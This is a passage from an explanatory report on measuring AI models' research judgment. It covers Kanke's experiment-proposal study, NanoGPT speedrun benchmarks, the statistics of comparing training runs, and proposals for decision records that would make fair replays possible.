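4. Kanke reran the evaluation code on a new machine to get the final result.
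5. Three auditors (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) judged whether each experiment was valid and how valuable it was.

Of the 415 proposals, 412 produced a result, and the models acting as judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. In a separate review, the three models used as auditors identified experiments that went beyond the original paper and few researchers would have thought of.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (alone) | Sound, valuable and new, out of 5 (team) | Beyond the paper and not obvious |
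|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 3.71 | 42 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 10 of 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.57 | 3.29 | 42 of 70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.43 | 2.86 | 7 of 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.71 | 2.00 | 13 of 70 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 12 of 70 |

The four larger models produced many worthwhile experiments, but there is little evidence that they could tell which of their own were best. The experiment a model picked as its best was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But that was only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the model had written down first, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 15.

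Designing an experiment didn't measurably help a model predict the experiment's result. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh instance of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five plans.

Even after an experiment is run, someone has to decide what the result means. On one paper, four plans tested essentially the same hypothesis. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra tended to set strict thresholds and had the lowest pass rate of the six models. An evaluator who counted passes would have ranked it last, even though it tied for the most experiments that were original by the reviewers' definition.

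The auditors also knew the results when they rated each experiment's value, and they gave higher rankings to experiments that had passed. Kanke attributes most of this to clearer evidence, but outcome bias could have contributed. Two of the three auditors were among the models under test, and no human researchers did the same task. A panel of people could rate the plans before seeing any results, which would separate the quality of a choice from its outcome.

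The method is cheap. Based on the average costs Kanke reports, proposing and running all 415 experiments cost about $1,600, or about $4 each, excluding the audits.

### Speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as little time as possible, so entries can be scored without a judge. METR (2026) counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Any change that makes training faster counts, so a model isn't penalized for taking a different approach from the human record holders.

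*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* replays this history. In each of its 19 tasks, a model receives the program behind one record and tries to reproduce the next improvement. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) to a description like a research paper's. The model has to find an improvement itself if it gets no hint, but with one, the test mostly measures whether it can implement someone else's idea. The models available in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

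Newer models have an advantage that may have nothing to do with judgment. The records are public and come with explanations, so a model trained on them may have memorized the next step. The recorded sequence also leaves out contributors' failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many poor ideas a person had to reject to find each good one.

Competing against the current record reduces the memory problem, because nobody has published the next step. The company Prime Intellect runs agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's parameters) and a few related settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. This result came from two weeks in which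 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 together made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of GPU time.

A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models and measures how much of the gap to the human record each model closed.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Length of run | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 steps | 2,726 steps | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
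| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 steps | 2,920 steps | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 steps | 2,930 steps | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 steps | 3,042 steps | 6.1 days | 35.9% |

These percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps and a record of 2,600. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 percent of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36 percent. Most of Fable 5's final lead appeared later, in a run that lasted three times as long. Sustaining progress for nine days is valuable, but it differs from choosing well with little time. The table also uses each model's best result, which favours models with more attempts.

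A tighter budget makes each choice matter more. METR assesses new models with a constrained version of the competition, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported METR's finding that the model did markedly better on this version than Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, but did not give the scores. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for similar tasks. In November, METR based its favourable assessment of Mythos 5.2 mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

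Good results on such tasks are no longer unusual. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But METR suspects that feedback in much real AI research is sparser and more expensive than in evaluations. In a speedrun, the model can check an idea within minutes. METR (2026) also warned in July that reports of AI contributions to the speedrun favour successes, and that the size of those contributions relative to human effort is hard to assess.

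### The cost of a reliable comparison

Two otherwise identical training runs usually end with slightly different scores because their random starting values and data order differ. Suppose the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one of two proposed changes is better by 1 point on average. If the evaluator runs each change once, the better one will score higher only 76 percent of the time.

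To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

runs of each change. Here that is 16 of each, or 32 in all. At $50 a run, the comparison costs $1,600. If the true difference were half a point, it would take 128 runs and $6,400. At $50,000 a run, even the easier comparison would cost $1.6 million, which is why this method suits small experiments.

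The evaluator can save money by measuring average judgment across many decisions instead of settling each one. Running the human's and the model's choices once each at 129 decision points, the number in Anthropic's replay, would take 258 runs and cost $12,900. Noise between runs would add only √2/√129, or about 0.12 points, to the standard error of the average difference. Running each choice 16 times would cost $206,400 and would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 129 decisions. As in the medical examinations, money is usually better spent on more cases than on more detail about each one. Averaging requires outcomes on a common scale, such as days saved or final score.

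Repeating a run does not help if the person or model carrying it out makes the same mistake every time. In Kanke's study, the auditors judged 18 percent of the experiments run by Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3 percent of those run by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two worked on different papers, so the difference may not be entirely due to skill. Still, an idea could fail because of the person or model that implemented it. Having both models implement the same sample of ideas would show how often that happens.

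A short experiment can also miss most of an idea's value. Suppose the researcher considers spending a week on a program that checks every data file before training. Choice B would fix the current run sooner, because removing the corrupted files takes one day. But if the program prevented one five-day failure every few months, it would soon be worth far more. Short experiments can overstate an idea's value too, as when a speedrun technique works on a small model but not on a large one.

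### Why reruns do not settle whether a choice was sensible

Reruns also leave out what the researcher could have known. Suppose that, on the evidence in *s*, there was a 60 percent chance that the learning rate was at fault, but the files were in fact corrupt. If the evaluator repeats the run 20 times with a lower learning rate, all 20 may crash. Those crashes would count as only one piece of evidence against A, because the same corrupt files caused all of them. The researcher was uncertain about what was wrong with the run, and repeating it does not recreate that uncertainty.

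Twenty different crashes with similar evidence would be more informative, because the learning rate should be at fault in about 12 of them. If an evaluator cannot find 20 similar cases, the best substitute is a record of what the researcher believed, and why, before the result came in.

### Writing the decision down first

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, a proposal published in *PLOS Biology* on December 3, Trattner (2026) recommends keeping a decision record for work that involves AI. Journals already ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which of their choices it shaped. Trattner argues that a short record kept during the work would let others check those choices. The record is meant for accountability, not for scoring models, but an evaluator could also use it to see whether an apparently human decision was a model's suggestion.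 Without that check, a replay may compare a model with an earlier model's advice rather than with human judgment.

Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history* asks for more detail because it is concerned with teaching and testing scientific taste. Its proposed record has six parts:

- the evidence available at the time;
- the options considered, including any that someone dismissed in a sentence;
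- the expected result, confidence and cost of each option;
- the choice and the reason for it;
- what happened next;
- how the result changed the scientist's view.

Scientists would write and timestamp the first four before the outcome, and would record disagreements instead of averaging them into one explanation. If two engineers wanted to check the data and a third wanted to lower the learning rate, the record would contain both positions. An evaluator could then base partial credit on votes cast before anyone knew the answer. None of the expert panels described earlier could guarantee this for a past research project.

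An evaluator can also score recorded probabilities without running any alternatives. If the researcher gives A a 60 percent chance of working and a model gives it 30 percent, their squared errors after A fails are 0.36 and 0.09. One result means little, but scores over 100 decisions would show whose forecasts were more accurate, even if the model would have chosen differently every time. Forecasting is only part of research judgment, though, because a researcher also has to think of the options.

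Air Street Press's main objection to its own proposal is that once decisions are logged and scored, "people log for the record post-facto". A researcher whose manager reads the entries might write a confident justification for a hunch, or choose an option because it is easier to defend than an unusual test. A timestamp can prove when somebody wrote an entry, but not that the entry gives the real reason. Air Street Press prefers ten minutes of honest reflection per decision to an hour of performance. Keeping the entries out of performance reviews and hiding them from managers until the project ends would probably help.

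The outcome also needs a careful label. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative medical studies, of which only 30 percent discussed statistical power, their chance of detecting a real effect. Without such details, readers can't tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was too weak to detect an effect. Similarly, if a researcher mistyped the new learning rate, it would be misleading to record that "lowering the learning rate failed."

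### What a fair replay needs

Evaluators would need somewhat more than the six parts, because they have to reconstruct the decision for a system that was not there when it was made. The table shows what the researcher might have written before choosing A.

| What to record before the result | Example | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, including anything not in the files | Saved code and logs; "we had this crash last month and it was the learning rate" | Gives the model the same information as the researcher |
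| Options considered | Lower the learning rate, check the data, try other machines | Shows which other choices seemed reasonable |
| Expected result and cost of each | Learning rate: 60% chance of a fix, two days to be sure | Lets a judge assess the bet separately from its result |
| Practical limits | No spare machines until Thursday | Stops a judge from crediting an option nobody could have used |
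| Choice, reasons and disagreements | Lower the learning rate; one colleague would check the data first | Allows more than one acceptable answer |

The test should give the model the evidence and the limits, but it should include the list of options only if the task is to rank them. If the task is to generate ideas, the list would give away part of the answer. Judges should compare the choices before they see the outcome. The laboratory should also keep the record out of training data and away from any search tool the model can use.

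Expected results should be more precise than "it will work". In Kanke's study, four plans passed or failed depending on whether the threshold was 5 or 8 points. They would have been easier to compare if each had stated a range of likely results.

The evaluator should choose in advance which decisions to include, for instance by picking random times during the week. If researchers record only the decisions that seem important, they will miss routine choices that later turn out to matter. Picking decisions after the project ends would bring back the selection problem in Anthropic's 129 detours.

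Kanke's design also suggests a way to check whether a log is complete. A colleague who knows the field but not the project reads the entry with the researcher's forecasts removed and predicts the results of the same options. If the researcher's predictions are much more accurate over many decisions, the log is probably missing something the researcher knew. Kanke's models had no such advantage, but Kanke notes that this may partly be because they had to write plans complete enough for another model to carry out. Human researchers' notes are rarely that complete.

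A log still records outcomes only for the options that someone tried. Air Street Press recommends that laboratories sometimes "run the runner-up" when two options are plausible and the stakes justify the cost, and suggests that funders reserve a small part of a grant for this. If laboratories chose some of those decisions at random, the results from that sample would not be skewed toward cases where somebody already had doubts. A laboratory that also ran its second choice for a random tenth of its decisions would learn how often that choice would have been better. Its experiments would cost about 10 percent more, if both options cost about the same.
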